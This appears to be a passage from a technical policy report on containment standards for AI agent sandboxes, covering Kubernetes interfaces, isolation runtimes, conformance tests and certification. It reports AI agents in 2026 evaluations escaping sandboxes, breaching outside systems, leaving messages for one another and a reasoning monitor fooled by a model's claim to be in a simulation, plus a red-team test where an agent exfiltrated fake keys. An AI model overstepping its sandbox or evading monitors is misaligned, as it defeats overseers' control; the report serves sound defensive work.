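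OpenAI's sandboxes would probably have passed, because their network controls refused direct connections. A better test would also cover every service that the sandbox can reach and check whether two sandboxes can exchange messages through one of them. Even that test might have missed unknown flaws, so the standard would also need a second limit that holds after the first has failed. For example, a separate firewall could allow the package service to contact only a few listed software sources. Agents that took over the service could then have reached far fewer systems.

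The test would not have helped AISI, which had deliberately allowed access to the whole internet. A standard could require operators to justify such a choice, but the decision would still be theirs. AISI concluded that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

No sandbox standard could have fixed everything that went wrong. The OpenAI agents got into Hugging Face partly by using keys that Hugging Face users had already exposed publicly, and Hugging Face's own systems also had flaws.

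### Alerts and the people who receive them

Monitoring failures appear in all the official reports and are the hardest of these failures to address with a standard. OpenAI had working alerts in June and early July, so it would have satisfied a rule requiring alerts, yet the evaluations continued. A rule specifying who must stop a run, and how quickly, would have been more useful.

Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do. The companies have responded mainly by having software read the models' written reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat generous because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

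Anthropic ran the same kind of check on its three July incidents. Its new live monitors, which block actions during a run, caught the behavior reliably. The monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true.

Ordinary security tools raised the alerts that finally exposed the OpenAI and AISI incidents. One detected unusual use of login permissions and the other unusual network traffic, and neither relied on the model's description of its actions.

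## Common interfaces for requesting a sandbox

An agent framework usually gets its sandboxes from other software, and much of the request already has a standard form. Container tools share standard formats for packaging a program and describing the process that runs it. Kubernetes, which runs containers across many servers, adds a standard way to choose the isolation technology. Since November 2025, the Kubernetes community has also been developing an interface made for agents. The same request can now work with several isolation boundaries, but whoever runs the servers still makes most decisions about protection.

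### The Open Container Initiative's two formats

The Open Container Initiative (OCI) is an industry group that Docker and other companies founded in 2015. Its image specification defines an image as a package of layers (archives of files), a short configuration with the default command and user, and a manifest that identifies each part by a cryptographic hash. If an operator packages convert.py with Python, any OCI tool can unpack the layers and get the same file tree. The image has no field for specifying what the program may access when it runs.

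The runtime specification covers config.json, the file from which runc builds a container. It also defines five operations that every runtime must support: create, start, kill and delete a container, and report its state. Both specifications reached version 1.0 in July 2017, and later versions have mostly added features.

runc, gVisor and Kata Containers can all start from the same config.json, but they apply its settings in different kernels: runc in the host's, gVisor in its own Sentry, and Kata in the guest kernel of a virtual machine. Even single fields can differ in effect. runc loads the file's seccomp filter into the host kernel, while gVisor by default ignores that filter and relies on the Sentry's own.

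Most of the restrictions are optional, so even the Daytona sandbox without a seccomp filter could have followed the specification exactly.

### Kubernetes and RuntimeClass

Kubernetes manages a cluster of servers and runs programs in pods, each of which holds one or more containers that share a network address. An operator submits a description of a pod, and Kubernetes picks a server for it. A Kubernetes program on that server sends a request to start the pod to a container manager, such as containerd. The request follows the Container Runtime Interface (CRI), which lets Kubernetes work with different container managers. containerd then passes the settings to runc or to an adapter for another runtime.

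In containerd's threat model, each of these handovers is a trust boundary, and access to containerd's local socket is equivalent to administrator access to the machine. An agent framework should therefore request sandboxes through Kubernetes and have no access to that socket.

A RuntimeClass links a name to a runtime. In an example from Augment Code, which sells coding agents, the name "gvisor" refers to gVisor's runtime, runsc. A pod selects this runtime with one line, runtimeClassName, and the CRI request passes the choice to containerd.

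Solace's *Sandbox Pod Runtimes* warns customers that Kubernetes rejects a pod if its `runtimeClassName` field names a RuntimeClass that the cluster lacks. A misspelled name therefore stops the pod from starting. If the field is missing, Kubernetes reports no error and runs the pod in an ordinary container with the default runtime, which is usually runc.

A RuntimeClass name does not guarantee a particular runtime, because administrators choose the name and could link "gvisor" to runc. The names also vary between clouds. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) uses "gvisor" for Google's Kubernetes service and "kata-vm-isolation" for Microsoft's. gVisor's own options, including the one that lets the Sentry open host files itself, are usually set in a file on each server, so they don't appear in the pod's description.

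### Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

Kubernetes works best with programs that run as many identical copies. An agent needs its own files and a fixed identity, and it may sit idle for hours between bursts of work. According to Kubernetes (2026), an operator could approximate this setup by combining three kinds of Kubernetes object for each agent, but managing that at scale "becomes an operational nightmare". Agent Sandbox replaces the combination with one interface. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) presented it at launch as a new standard for running agents.

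The main resource, Sandbox, describes a single pod with a stable hostname and storage that can survive restarts. A controller, which is a program that keeps the cluster in line with such descriptions, creates the pod. It can also pause the pod, resume it or delete it at a set time. Three optional resources make large numbers of sandboxes easier to manage:

- A SandboxTemplate is a reusable blueprint with an image, resource limits and initial security settings.
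- A SandboxWarmPool keeps sandboxes made from a template running before anyone needs them.
- A SandboxClaim requests a sandbox from a pool.

Suppose a company's platform team writes a template for short Python jobs and keeps ten sandboxes ready. When a user asks for the price list in euros, the agent framework submits a claim. The controller assigns a waiting sandbox and starts a replacement for the pool. The framework then connects to the sandbox and sends it convert.py. Red Hat (2026), which sells its own build of Agent Sandbox, promotes this division of labor, in which developers write the application and a platform team sets the isolation boundary.

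*Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026) reports that Google's managed version can allocate 300 sandboxes per second in each cluster, with 90% of allocations finishing within 200 ms. It does not describe the test. The 200 ms figure measures how long a framework waits for a sandbox that has already started, so it is not comparable with the start-up times of gVisor or Firecracker. But it does make faster start-up a less convincing reason to choose a weak boundary, because a pool of sandboxes started in advance can hide a second of start-up time, though the idle sandboxes use memory.

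Agent Sandbox provides no isolation of its own. Its *Overview* describes it as an orchestrator that relies on runtimes such as gVisor and Kata, which it selects through RuntimeClass. The page's simple example gives a Sandbox a name and an image but no runtimeClassName, so copying it on a cluster with the usual defaults would create a runc container. Agent Sandbox has supported Kata since its launch, although Kaiser (2025) acknowledged in *Open Collaboration for Secure AI Workloads* that the documentation for Kata support was still limited.

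### The same request with three runtimes

The platform team can change the isolation boundary without telling the framework's developers. For example, it could create three versions of the Python template, one with no runtimeClassName, one with "gvisor" and one with "kata", where the cluster maps the last two names to gVisor and Kata Containers. With each version, the framework submits the same claim, sends the same script and gets back the same prices in euros.

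| | No runtimeClassName | "gvisor" | "kata" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that receives the script's system calls | The host's | gVisor's Sentry | A guest kernel in a virtual machine |
| What an attacker must usually defeat to reach the host | The host kernel | The Sentry, then the host kernel | The guest kernel, then the hypervisor or the virtual devices |
| Requirement for the server | Linux | Linux with gVisor installed | Linux with Kata and hardware virtualization |
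| Result of contacting an unlisted website | Depends on the network rules | The same | The same |

The last row is the same for all three sandboxes because Kubernetes applies network rules to the pod, whichever runtime the pod uses. The script can send the prices anywhere from any of the sandboxes if there are no rules. With suitable rules, all three would pass the unlisted-address test, so the test can't be used to distinguish a runc container from a virtual machine.

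An interface standard specifies the form of a request, so that a customer can change suppliers without rewriting software. A protection standard would instead specify a result, such as requiring that a single flaw in the host kernel not be enough to allow escape. Agent Sandbox works well as an interface standard. Its documentation page *gVisor Isolation* explains that the interface manages a sandbox's life cycle, and that operators running untrusted code will often want to combine it with isolation.

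Leaving the boundary open is useful because a company that runs only its own reviewed scripts may not need a virtual machine, and a fixed list of technologies would soon be out of date. In November 2026, for example, AWS introduced Nitro Sandboxes, which can give a single pod its own virtual machine. According to *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), these virtual machines run beside the customer's rented server instead of inside it. On supported AWS servers, it therefore doesn't matter that many rented machines cannot run virtual machines of their own. The name "AWS Nitro Sandbox" doesn't specify the level of protection, because the service has two modes. One protects the host and neighboring programs from the sandbox, and the other also protects the sandbox from the host's administrators.

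An operator can set minimum requirements for sandboxes with an admission policy, a set of rules that Kubernetes checks before it accepts an object. Agent Sandbox provides a ready-made one, *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)*, which rejects any Sandbox that does not select gVisor and forbids access to the host's network and folders, extra privileges and running as root. In the project's tests, Kubernetes accepts the one compliant sandbox and rejects 17 that violate the policy.

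Those tests run only the part of Kubernetes that checks requests, so no sandbox ever starts. They are good evidence that Kubernetes refuses a bad request, but they don't measure how well gVisor contains an agent. The policy also requires the exact name "gvisor" and labels specific to Google's service. It would reject a Kata sandbox with its own kernel, but accept a runc container on a cluster where someone had linked the name "gvisor" to runc. A better rule would specify the protection required, and someone would have to check the servers as well as the request.

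gVisor's developers have run into the reverse problem. Perot and Chen (2026), in *gVisor is being donated to CNCF*, complain that auditors and regulators often treat virtualization as a synonym for security, which has slowed gVisor's adoption. They have an interest in the matter, and their statement that gVisor is as secure as a virtual machine needs more evidence than their complaint does. But the escape from an off-the-shelf virtual machine in August 2026 supports them on the narrower point that the word "virtualization" is a poor test.

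### Agent Substrate's shared workers

Agent Sandbox gives each agent its own pod. Agent Substrate, a project Google introduced in May 2026, runs many agents in turn on a small set of pods. In its vocabulary, an agent or other application is an actor, and a pod ready to run one is a worker.

When a request arrives for a suspended actor, Agent Substrate picks a free worker and restores the actor's memory and files from a snapshot. The actor then runs in a gVisor sandbox or a microVM. According to the documentation for kagent, a framework built on Agent Substrate, the system saves a new snapshot once the actor goes idle and frees the worker for another actor. Agent Substrate's stated resume time is less than 500 ms.

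The project's demonstration ran about 250 actors on eight workers. Each worker runs one actor at a time, so no more than 3.2% of the actors could be active at once. Sharing workers this way suits agents that spend most of the day waiting for people, but an agent that compiles software for hours gains nothing from it. Even if each of the 250 actors were busy only 10% of the time, an average of 25 would need a worker at any moment, and most of them would have to wait.

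Royal and Hockin explain that millions of very short tool calls would overwhelm the normal Kubernetes control software. Agent Substrate therefore uses Kubernetes to supply servers and pods, but resumes actors through its own control software. DZone reports that, by default, Agent Substrate keeps records of actors and their assignments in a separate database, Redis or Valkey.

This design changes what an auditor has to check. The admission policy above covers Sandbox objects but not actors, so a company that adopted Agent Substrate would need another rule for actors. The snapshots contain whatever was in an agent's memory, which might include the user's tax return, so the service that stores them becomes part of the trusted computing base.

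The platform team again chooses the boundary. CNCF's *Is a Pod the Right Deployment Unit for an AI Agent?* (2026) includes a sample configuration that specifies gVisor in both the worker settings and the actor template. Agent Substrate has stricter network defaults than a bare Kubernetes pod. Actors have no network access until a policy grants it, and a gateway outside the sandbox adds keys to permitted requests. Google engineer Benjamin Elder summed up the approach as "Don't let the agent touch the credentials" in an interview reported in Anthony's *Agent sandboxing* (2026).

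Both projects accept ordinary OCI containers, so an operator can move the same packaged agent from one to the other, but the two take different sandbox requests. Orka, a tool for running agent tasks on Kubernetes, has a separate provider for each, and its users must prepare a worker pool and an actor template before it can use Agent Substrate. A framework that supports only SandboxClaim would need new code to use Agent Substrate.

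### OpenShell and WebAssembly components

NVIDIA's OpenShell has its own interface above all of these, and operators can swap the isolation technology beneath it. On Kubernetes, its compute driver uses Agent Sandbox. *feat(kubernetes): support agent-sandbox v1beta1* (TaylorMutch, 2026) added support for the newer version of that interface in June and kept support for the older one, because both were still in use. OpenShell's network policy still works when operators change the isolation technology, but users have to rewrite it if they leave OpenShell.

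WebAssembly has a different kind of interface, a typed list of the functions a module needs from outside and the functions it offers. A module with such a list is called a component, and developers write the lists in a shared language called WIT. WASI, WebAssembly's system interface, has used components since version 0.2, released in January 2024.

For the price list, a developer could define a component that needs only two functions, one that reads prices and one that takes a currency code and returns today's rate. An operator can read the list of required functions before running the component. If that list includes no general network function, the component cannot contact arbitrary websites. Unlike a SandboxClaim, the interface itself limits what the program can reach.

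The list of functions a component requests is less informative if it includes WASI's standard functions for files and web requests, because it doesn't show which folders or domains the operator will allow.

### Versions and maturity

The older interfaces are stable, while those made for agents are still changing. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and several of the newer projects, calls its experimental stage "Sandbox", so a "CNCF Sandbox project" does not necessarily provide isolation.

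| Interface | Version and status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OCI image and runtime specifications | Stable since version 1.0 in 2017 |
| RuntimeClass | Stable since Kubernetes 1.20, released in 2020 |
| Agent Sandbox | Software version 1.0.2; the interface is still in beta, as v1beta1; needs Kubernetes 1.25 or later |
| Agent Substrate | Version 1.0, generally available on Google's cloud since November; CNCF experimental stage; needs Kubernetes 1.37 or later |
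| OpenShell | CNCF experimental stage since autumn 2026 |
| WebAssembly components | The basis of WASI since version 0.2 in 2024 |

Agent Sandbox has separate version numbers for its software and its interface, which are easy to confuse. The software has passed 1.0, but the interface is still in beta, and by Kubernetes convention a beta interface may change in ways that break existing requests. Royal and Hockin described the project's interfaces as stable in May 2026. In the middle of that year, a release candidate replaced v1alpha1 with v1beta1 and offered no way to convert existing objects, so testers had to start with a clean installation. Podala Narasimha's example from October still used v1alpha1.

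Agent Substrate has changed faster. In May, it was "not ready for production use" and its interfaces were almost certain to change (Agent Substrate, 2026). Less than six months later, *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF* (Bradstock, 2026) announced version 1.0. CNCF places Agent Substrate at its experimental stage, which is for projects not yet widely tested in production (CNCF, *Agent Substrate*, 2026), and lists OpenShell at the same stage (CNCF, 2026). A purchasing rule that named either project's interface today might need revision within a year.

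### What the shared interfaces leave out

Egress rules are the most obvious omission. The standard Kubernetes resource for them, NetworkPolicy, can list IP addresses and ports but not domain names. Podala Narasimha considers this insufficient because outside services change their addresses. Rules for domain names require an extra product such as Cilium, or resources specific to Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The Kubernetes networking group has worked on an experimental extension for domain names, but it has no effect unless the cluster's network software supports it. NetworkPolicy itself also depends on that support. Without it, Kubernetes accepts the policy but nothing enforces it.

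Rules for individual requests vary even more. Lens, which makes Kubernetes management software, has a format in which an operator can let an agent read and create support tickets but not delete them. OpenShell has its own format for similar rules. A company that used both would have to write the rule for the exchange-rate service twice and test that the two versions had the same effect.

Sandbox products handle credentials in similar ways, but they don't share a set of rules for doing so. Lens, OpenShell and Agent Substrate all keep the real key outside the sandbox and add it to permitted requests. *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* (Posta, 2026) describes the same method in agentgateway, an open-source proxy, and bases it on a published model called CB4A. A portable rule would have to specify the key, the permitted destination and where in the request the key belongs. Agent Substrate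 uses a shared standard, SPIFFE, for the certificate that identifies each actor, but its own policy determines which key that actor may use.

None of the Kubernetes interfaces has a field for a minimum level of isolation. A framework can request a template by name, but it cannot require a kernel separate from the host's and receive an error if the cluster can't provide one. Developers have to trust the platform team's choice or find out for themselves how the sandbox is isolated.

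Logging is slightly closer to a common standard. Version 0.1.1 of Agent Sandbox added optional support for OpenTelemetry, a widely used format for tracing a request through several programs. The format can record a refused connection or a stopped sandbox, but these projects have not agreed on which events to record or what to call them. An outside tester such as Irregular, which runs evaluations for several AI companies, may have to write separate alert rules for each company's sandboxes.

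## Writing requirements and testing conformance

None of the shared interfaces lets a framework require a minimum level of isolation, so a containment standard would have to define one. It could name a mechanism, such as "run every agent in a microVM", or state a property, such as "code with full control of the sandbox cannot reach an address outside the policy". An auditor can check for a mechanism by reading a configuration file. A property is closer to what buyers want, but verifying it requires testing.

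### Mechanisms and properties

Requirements that name a mechanism are easy to enforce. Kubernetes can refuse to start a sandbox that does not select gVisor, and two auditors will agree on whether a sandbox complies. Naming a mechanism is also a practical way to prepare for undiscovered flaws. There are sound architectural reasons to require a second kernel, even though no test can measure how much it would help against future attacks.

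The drawback is that products with the same mechanism can differ a great deal. In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked whether code in five sandboxes could reach 14 features used in past attacks on kernels and containers. They also checked whether the host process behind each sandbox had a seccomp filter.

| Product | Isolation | Features within reach, out of 14 | Filter on the host process |
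|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Its own kernel, the Sentry | 5 | On every thread |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 7 | On every thread |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 11 | None |
| Daytona | Container (runc) | 11 | None |
| Arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 12 | On 32 of 33 threads |

The counts don't show that Arrakis is weaker than a container, because a reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable and a flaw in a microVM's guest kernel doesn't by itself expose the host. But all three microVM products would meet a requirement to "use a microVM", even though one has no filter to restrict an attacker who takes over its host process.

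Different mechanisms also stop different attacks. In *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*, Geiger (2026) argues that OpenShell catches data leaving the sandbox but cannot stop kernel exploits, while Red Hat's sandboxed containers stop kernel exploits but cannot catch data leaving. Red Hat, which sells those containers, published the article. The contrast also depends on the setup, because OpenShell can run agents in virtual machines. Still, either product alone would satisfy a rule that required only "a sandbox".

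A requirement that specifies a property leaves the choice of technology to the supplier, so new products such as AWS's Nitro Sandboxes can qualify without an amendment to the standard. It also covers how the technology is configured. For example, a microVM with an unrestricted network card satisfies "use a microVM" but fails a requirement that the agent be unable to reach unlisted addresses.

A requirement that an agent "cannot" do something covers every possible attack, but testers can only try some of them. A property also means little until someone specifies the attacker. Prasakis makes this point about Seatbelt, the macOS process sandbox. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, as a container does, but also applies detailed rules inside that kernel. Whether it is stronger than another sandbox depends on the attacks the operator expects.

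The two kinds of requirement work best together, with the property as the binding rule and the mechanisms as part of the evidence that it holds. An operator would have to show that the agent cannot reach unlisted addresses and name the separate components that would all have to fail before it could.

### One requirement in full

A requirement for egress control might read as follows. The time limits are illustrative.

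| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | Code that has administrator rights in the sandbox and controls the first component that handles its requests. It can use any published flaw and cooperate with code in other sandboxes. It has neither the operator's login nor physical access to the machine. |
| Property | The code cannot exchange data with any address or sandbox outside the operator's policy. Looking up a domain name counts as exchanging data. Internal services that the sandbox can reach must follow the same policy. All of this holds while components start, crash and restart. |
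| Test | A tester inside the sandbox contacts a listed address, which must work, and a published set of unlisted ones, which must all fail. The set includes internal services and a neighboring sandbox. The tester then repeats the attempts with control of the first component, and again while the proxy restarts. A receiver outside the sandbox records anything that arrives. |
| Evidence | The version and settings of every component that enforces the policy, the test scripts, and the complete results. An inconclusive check does not count as a pass. |
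| Exceptions | The operator may add a destination after recording a reason, a responsible person and an end date within 90 days. Nobody may add the cloud's metadata service. |
| Patch deadline | The operator installs every new release of an enforcing component within 30 days, or within 7 if anyone has published a flaw that could defeat the property. An operator who misses the deadline stops running agents there. The tester repeats the test after each update. |

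The "first component" is the host kernel for an ordinary container, the Sentry for gVisor, the guest kernel for a microVM and the runtime for WebAssembly. The test gives the attacker control of this component, so a system cannot pass if one flaw is enough to defeat its containment, whichever technology the operator has chosen. An ordinary container could pass only if something outside the machine, such as a separate firewall, also enforced the list.

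Testers could check this without finding a real flaw. For a microVM, they can supply their own guest kernel. For gVisor, they can run a hostile test program under the restrictions that normally apply to the Sentry. For a container, the operator can give testers administrator rights on a test host.

The listed address has to work because a sandbox with a broken network connection would otherwise pass. The rule on inconclusive checks comes from Andronchik and Lokhmakov, who recorded each check as pass, fail, partial, inconclusive or skipped.

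Their findings also show why the patch deadline applies to every release. Arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, while Cloud Hypervisor's developers published 12 newer releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. The self-hosted version of E2B had used the same version of Firecracker for 399 days, and a fix for a potential escape had been available for at least 44 of them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could not determine which version E2B's own cloud service used, so they classed it as "opaque". A buyer would have the same problem unless the standard required suppliers to disclose versions.

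gVisor has a different pattern. For four flaws with public notices since 2023, its developers had released the fixes between 165 and 458 days before the notices appeared. If the deadline ran from the notice, an operator could run a vulnerable version for more than a year and still comply. A deadline for every release avoids this, though it costs the operator more updates and more repeated tests.

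Under this requirement, a script can still misuse the functions of a listed service. Preventing this would take a separate requirement for individual requests and for the permissions attached to each key.

### Levels for different agents

The full requirement would be excessive for many agents. The security engineer akingscote (2026) writes in *Sandboxing and AI* that off-the-shelf sandboxes may be enough for coding agents on a laptop, while cybersecurity evaluations need a whole system of controls around the sandbox. A standard could define levels of containment based on how well the agent can find and exploit flaws and how much harm it could do with its access. The more serious of the two would determine the level.

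| Level | Example | Assumed attacker | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A general coding agent converts a public price list and has no keys | A faulty script, or one that follows planted instructions | File and network limits that the script cannot turn off |
| 2 | The same agent handles customer records or has a key to a paid service | Code with administrator rights in the sandbox that uses published flaws | Keys and logs outside the sandbox, a separate kernel or equivalent protection, and patch deadlines |
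| 3 | An agent takes a cybersecurity evaluation or controls critical systems | Code that can find new flaws, control the first component and cooperate across sandboxes | The full egress requirement, live monitoring by someone with a duty to stop the run, and new attack tests for each model |

An agent can move up a level when its developer switches to a more capable model, even if the sandbox hasn't changed. The strength a boundary needs depends on the model, even if the boundary is independent of the agent framework. The level should therefore be assigned to a particular deployment, and the operator should review it whenever the model or its access changes.

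georgebuilds' *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* offers a more detailed scale that such levels could draw on. It scores a sandbox from 0 to 4 on each of seven layers: isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logs. A proxy that programs can ignore scores 1, however sophisticated it is. A sandbox with no network device scores 4 on the network layer. The first batch of scores lists 18 products.

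One sample result in the taxonomy is 4/4/4/0/2/-/2, where the dash means that the product does not address that layer. This sandbox has excellent isolation but no network restrictions. An average would hide the zero, so each level should set a minimum for every layer instead of an overall score. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also do not calculate an overall ranking, because operators care about different threats.

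Like any requirement that names a mechanism, the taxonomy's isolation scores can miss gaps in a particular implementation. Ordinary containers score 2, gVisor 3 and microVMs 4, so Microsandbox would score above gVisor even though its host process has no filter. Under the taxonomy, scores based only on documents and source code are preliminary, and high scores should ideally be supported by hands-on checks.

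### What a pass means today

Existing conformance programs mostly check that software written for one product will work on another.

The Open Container Initiative has tests for container runtimes and for registries, the servers that store images. The registry tests upload and download images. The runtime tests start containers with various settings in config.json and check from the inside that the settings took effect. Some check that the container rejects an action, such as a write to a read-only file system. But the tester chooses the settings, so a pass shows only that the runtime can apply a restriction when someone requests it, and no test of runc would have revealed Daytona's missing seccomp filter.

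CNCF's *Certified Kubernetes Software Conformance* describes a program meant to ensure that every vendor's version of Kubernetes supports the required interfaces. Vendors run a shared set of tests on a cluster and submit the results. By the end of 2025, more than 100 distributions and platforms were certified, according to Microsoft (2025). The tests leave out optional features such as enforcing network policies, so a certified cluster may ignore those policies.

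CNCF added an AI conformance program in November 2025. According to CNCF's *Kubernetes AI Conformance*, a vendor whose platform already has the ordinary Kubernetes certificate fills out a checklist and links to public evidence for each item. CNCF usually reviews the submission within ten business days, and the certificate lasts a year. Each certificate covers one product in one configuration. This would be a good rule for containment too, because settings can change the containment boundary.

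The number of certified AI platforms grew from 18 to 31 by March 2026, when CNCF (2026) announced that the program would also cover agents. CNCF promised that agents would be able to work "without the chance of escaping their assigned limits". The three new technical requirements in the announcement cover fast communication between pods, routing requests to models, and dividing a model's work among machines, and none of them tests whether an agent can escape its limits. Certification still relied on self-assessment, but CNCF planned to introduce automated tests later that year, along with standards that would include stronger sandboxing.

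Responsibility for the AI program has since moved from a temporary working group to a permanent Kubernetes group (Muñoz and Goyal, 2026, *From Working Group to SIG Architecture*). Both certificates cover the cluster. *Announcing the Workload Conformance Working Group* (Kubernetes, 2026) reports that no comparable standard exists for the applications that run on the cluster, and that operators still check each application by hand before maintenance or an upgrade.

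WebAssembly's test suite resembles a containment test. It gives the runtime many small modules with expected results, many of which are failures. The runtime has to reject an invalid module before running it and stop a module that reads beyond its memory. A runtime that passes may still have a compiler bug that appears only in larger programs. The suite also cannot cover the functions an operator supplies.

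gVisor's developers run the same system-call tests on Linux and on gVisor and compare the results. They also use the test suites of programming languages such as Python and Java. These tests, like Tencent's much larger set, measure whether programs behave as they would on Linux. They include errors that Linux itself would return, but a perfect score would say nothing about how hard it is to break out of the Sentry.

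### Tests that forbidden actions fail

Each test in a containment suite would attempt something the policy does not allow and pass only if the attempt failed. For the price list sandbox, the tests might look like this.

| Area | Attempt | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Inspect the running sandbox for missing filters, extra privileges and shared host folders | The settings match those the operator approved |
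| Egress | Contact an unlisted website, an internal service and another sandbox | Nothing arrives |
| Credentials | Search the sandbox for the exchange-rate key, then use the key's connection to change account settings | The key is absent and the proxy refuses the change |
| Logs | Trigger a refusal, then try to delete the record of it | The record survives outside the sandbox |
| Crash | Stop the proxy, the policy service or the logger in the middle of a request | Traffic stops until the component is working again |

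By default, OpenShell only logs violations of its rules on individual requests. A test of permitted requests would pass whether or not enforcement was on, so testing enforcement requires attempting a forbidden request.

The crash tests matter because engineers often design networks to keep traffic moving when a component breaks. A proxy built that way could pass every other test in the table and then let all traffic through after a crash. OpenShell and Tracekit Box are both designed to stop traffic when a key component fails, but an operator's installation might behave differently.

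The tests can be wrong. In Arrakis, the main thread of the host process has no seccomp filter, while the other 32 threads do. A tester who inspected only the main thread would have reported that the product had no filter.

### Sandbox comparisons by hand

Without a shared test suite, buyers rely on comparisons that individual engineers design and run. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), published by the security company Kudelski Security on 23 November 2026, compares nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. nono restricts a process through the host's kernel, Microsandbox uses a microVM, and OpenShell adds a network policy to whichever boundary the operator selects. Because they work so differently, anyone comparing them has to decide which properties matter and what a fair configuration is for each.

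Comparisons by different people are also hard to combine. Prasakis tested two of Kudelski's four products, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested one, Microsandbox. Prasakis checked convenient features, while Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined the isolation software. A good result in one comparison therefore can't substitute for a missing result in another.

TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* describes one such test. In September 2026, TNG created a fake project containing a file of keys and some user data, and put more fake secrets in a folder outside it. It told agents running on Claude models to break out of the sandbox, and turned off the framework's permission prompts so that only the sandbox could stop them. The agents tried to read the key file, read and write outside the project, reach the internet, send data out and run dangerous commands.

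None of the four sandboxes blocked everything. Claude Code's built-in sandbox prevented harmful writes but not reads or network access, and the agent sent the fake keys to an outside server. On Linux, nono could not block access to an individual file inside a permitted folder. TNG's own tool, OMAC, blocked the key file and everything outside the project, and sent network traffic through a proxy. In TNG's Docker-based sandbox, the agent deleted the container's files but did not damage the host. This result could count as a failure to block a dangerous command or as successful containment, depending on the property being tested.

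The result for Claude Code conflicts with Anthropic's statement that the same sandbox blocks the network by default. The settings or the version may explain the difference, but TNG's report does not include enough detail to tell. TNG also built two of the four products. A published suite with fixed scripts and recorded settings would let someone else repeat the test and resolve the discrepancy.

An agent used as the attacker may try something that no test author thought of, but if nothing gets out, the model may have refused or given up early. Scripts always make the attempt, so a good suite would use them for the pass or fail result and use agents to look for new attacks to script.

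### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a tester runs 300 trials and the sandbox holds every time. If each trial has the same probability p of failing, and the trials are independent, the probability of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

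A 1% failure rate is high for an agent that runs often, because it gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 runs. Rarer failures take far more trials to detect. In Anthropic's evaluations, Claude broke into outside systems in about one of every 23,500 runs. A tester who sampled 300 runs at that rate would have had a 98.7% chance of seeing no break-ins. Ruling out such a rate with 95% confidence would take about 70,500 trials without a break-in.

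Even those numbers are too optimistic for security, because the formula holds only if future attempts resemble the trials. If only one input in a million triggers a flaw, a tester who tries 300 random inputs has a 0.03% chance of finding it and will probably report a failure rate below 1%. That rate is correct for random inputs, but an attacker who knows the right input will succeed every time.

Attempts by real agents are not independent either. An agent can read an error message and change its approach, and the agents in OpenAI's evaluation left messages for one another, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. Running the same script 300 times against the same settings, meanwhile, may amount to a single trial.

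The formula is still useful for failures that involve chance. A sandbox might connect to the network a few milliseconds before its rules load, so whether a script gets through could depend on timing. After 300 restarts without a leak, a tester can reasonably report that the leak rate is probably below 1% for that script on that machine.

### Why test at all?

One undiscovered flaw can defeat a sandbox completely, even if the sandbox has passed its tests. A passed test could even do harm if it makes buyers overconfident, so a standard should not let anyone, including whoever issues its certificates, describe a product as escape-proof.

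Many failures come from simple mistakes that a test would reveal, such as the open connection in Irregular's environments. Tests also catch regressions, where an update breaks something that used to work or changes a default setting. These tests are easy enough to run before every evaluation and after every update, and the 2026 failures show that such mistakes can do real damage. This justifies requiring them, as long as the results list what the tester tried, on which versions and on what date.

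Showing that the boundary is sound requires other evidence, such as independent attacks, code review and fuzzing, in which software generates huge numbers of malformed inputs to find crashes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found continuous public fuzzing for gVisor but for none of the three microVM engines in their study.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also warn against treating a clean record as evidence of safety. They left libkrun, which Microsandbox uses, out of their ranking on known flaws because, although it has had no published flaws, its developers do no fuzzing and no academic study has examined it. runc has had 16 published flaws, 13 of them escapes. A purchasing rule requiring "no known vulnerabilities" would favor libkrun because hardly anyone has looked for flaws in it.

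## Certificates and attestation

Suppose a ministry hires a supplier to run the price list agent, and the contract includes the egress requirement described earlier. The supplier can run every test, but the ministry cannot repeat the tests because it has no access to the supplier's servers. It could ask for a certificate, which covers either a product version or an organization's practices. It could also ask for attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware or firmware of what software a particular machine has loaded. A certificate may take evaluators months, and it does not cover the machine that runs convert.py today. Attestation identifies the software on that machine in seconds but does not assess its quality.

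### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. About 30 countries recognize each other's certificates, though only up to a modest level of scrutiny. A protection profile lists the requirements for one type of product. The US program, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), published version 1.1 of its virtualization profile in 2021.

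The developer chooses the version and settings to certify and pays a licensed private laboratory to evaluate them. The laboratory reads the documentation, runs the tests in the profile and searches public sources for known flaws. NIAP reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

Much of the virtualization profile would suit a containment standard. It requires the hypervisor to keep virtual machines apart unless an administrator connects them, and to clear memory before another machine reuses it. The hypervisor must also check the values that a guest passes to virtual devices, and block access to devices outside the guest's configuration. But the profile is for hypervisors, so gVisor and WebAssembly runtimes would need their own profiles.

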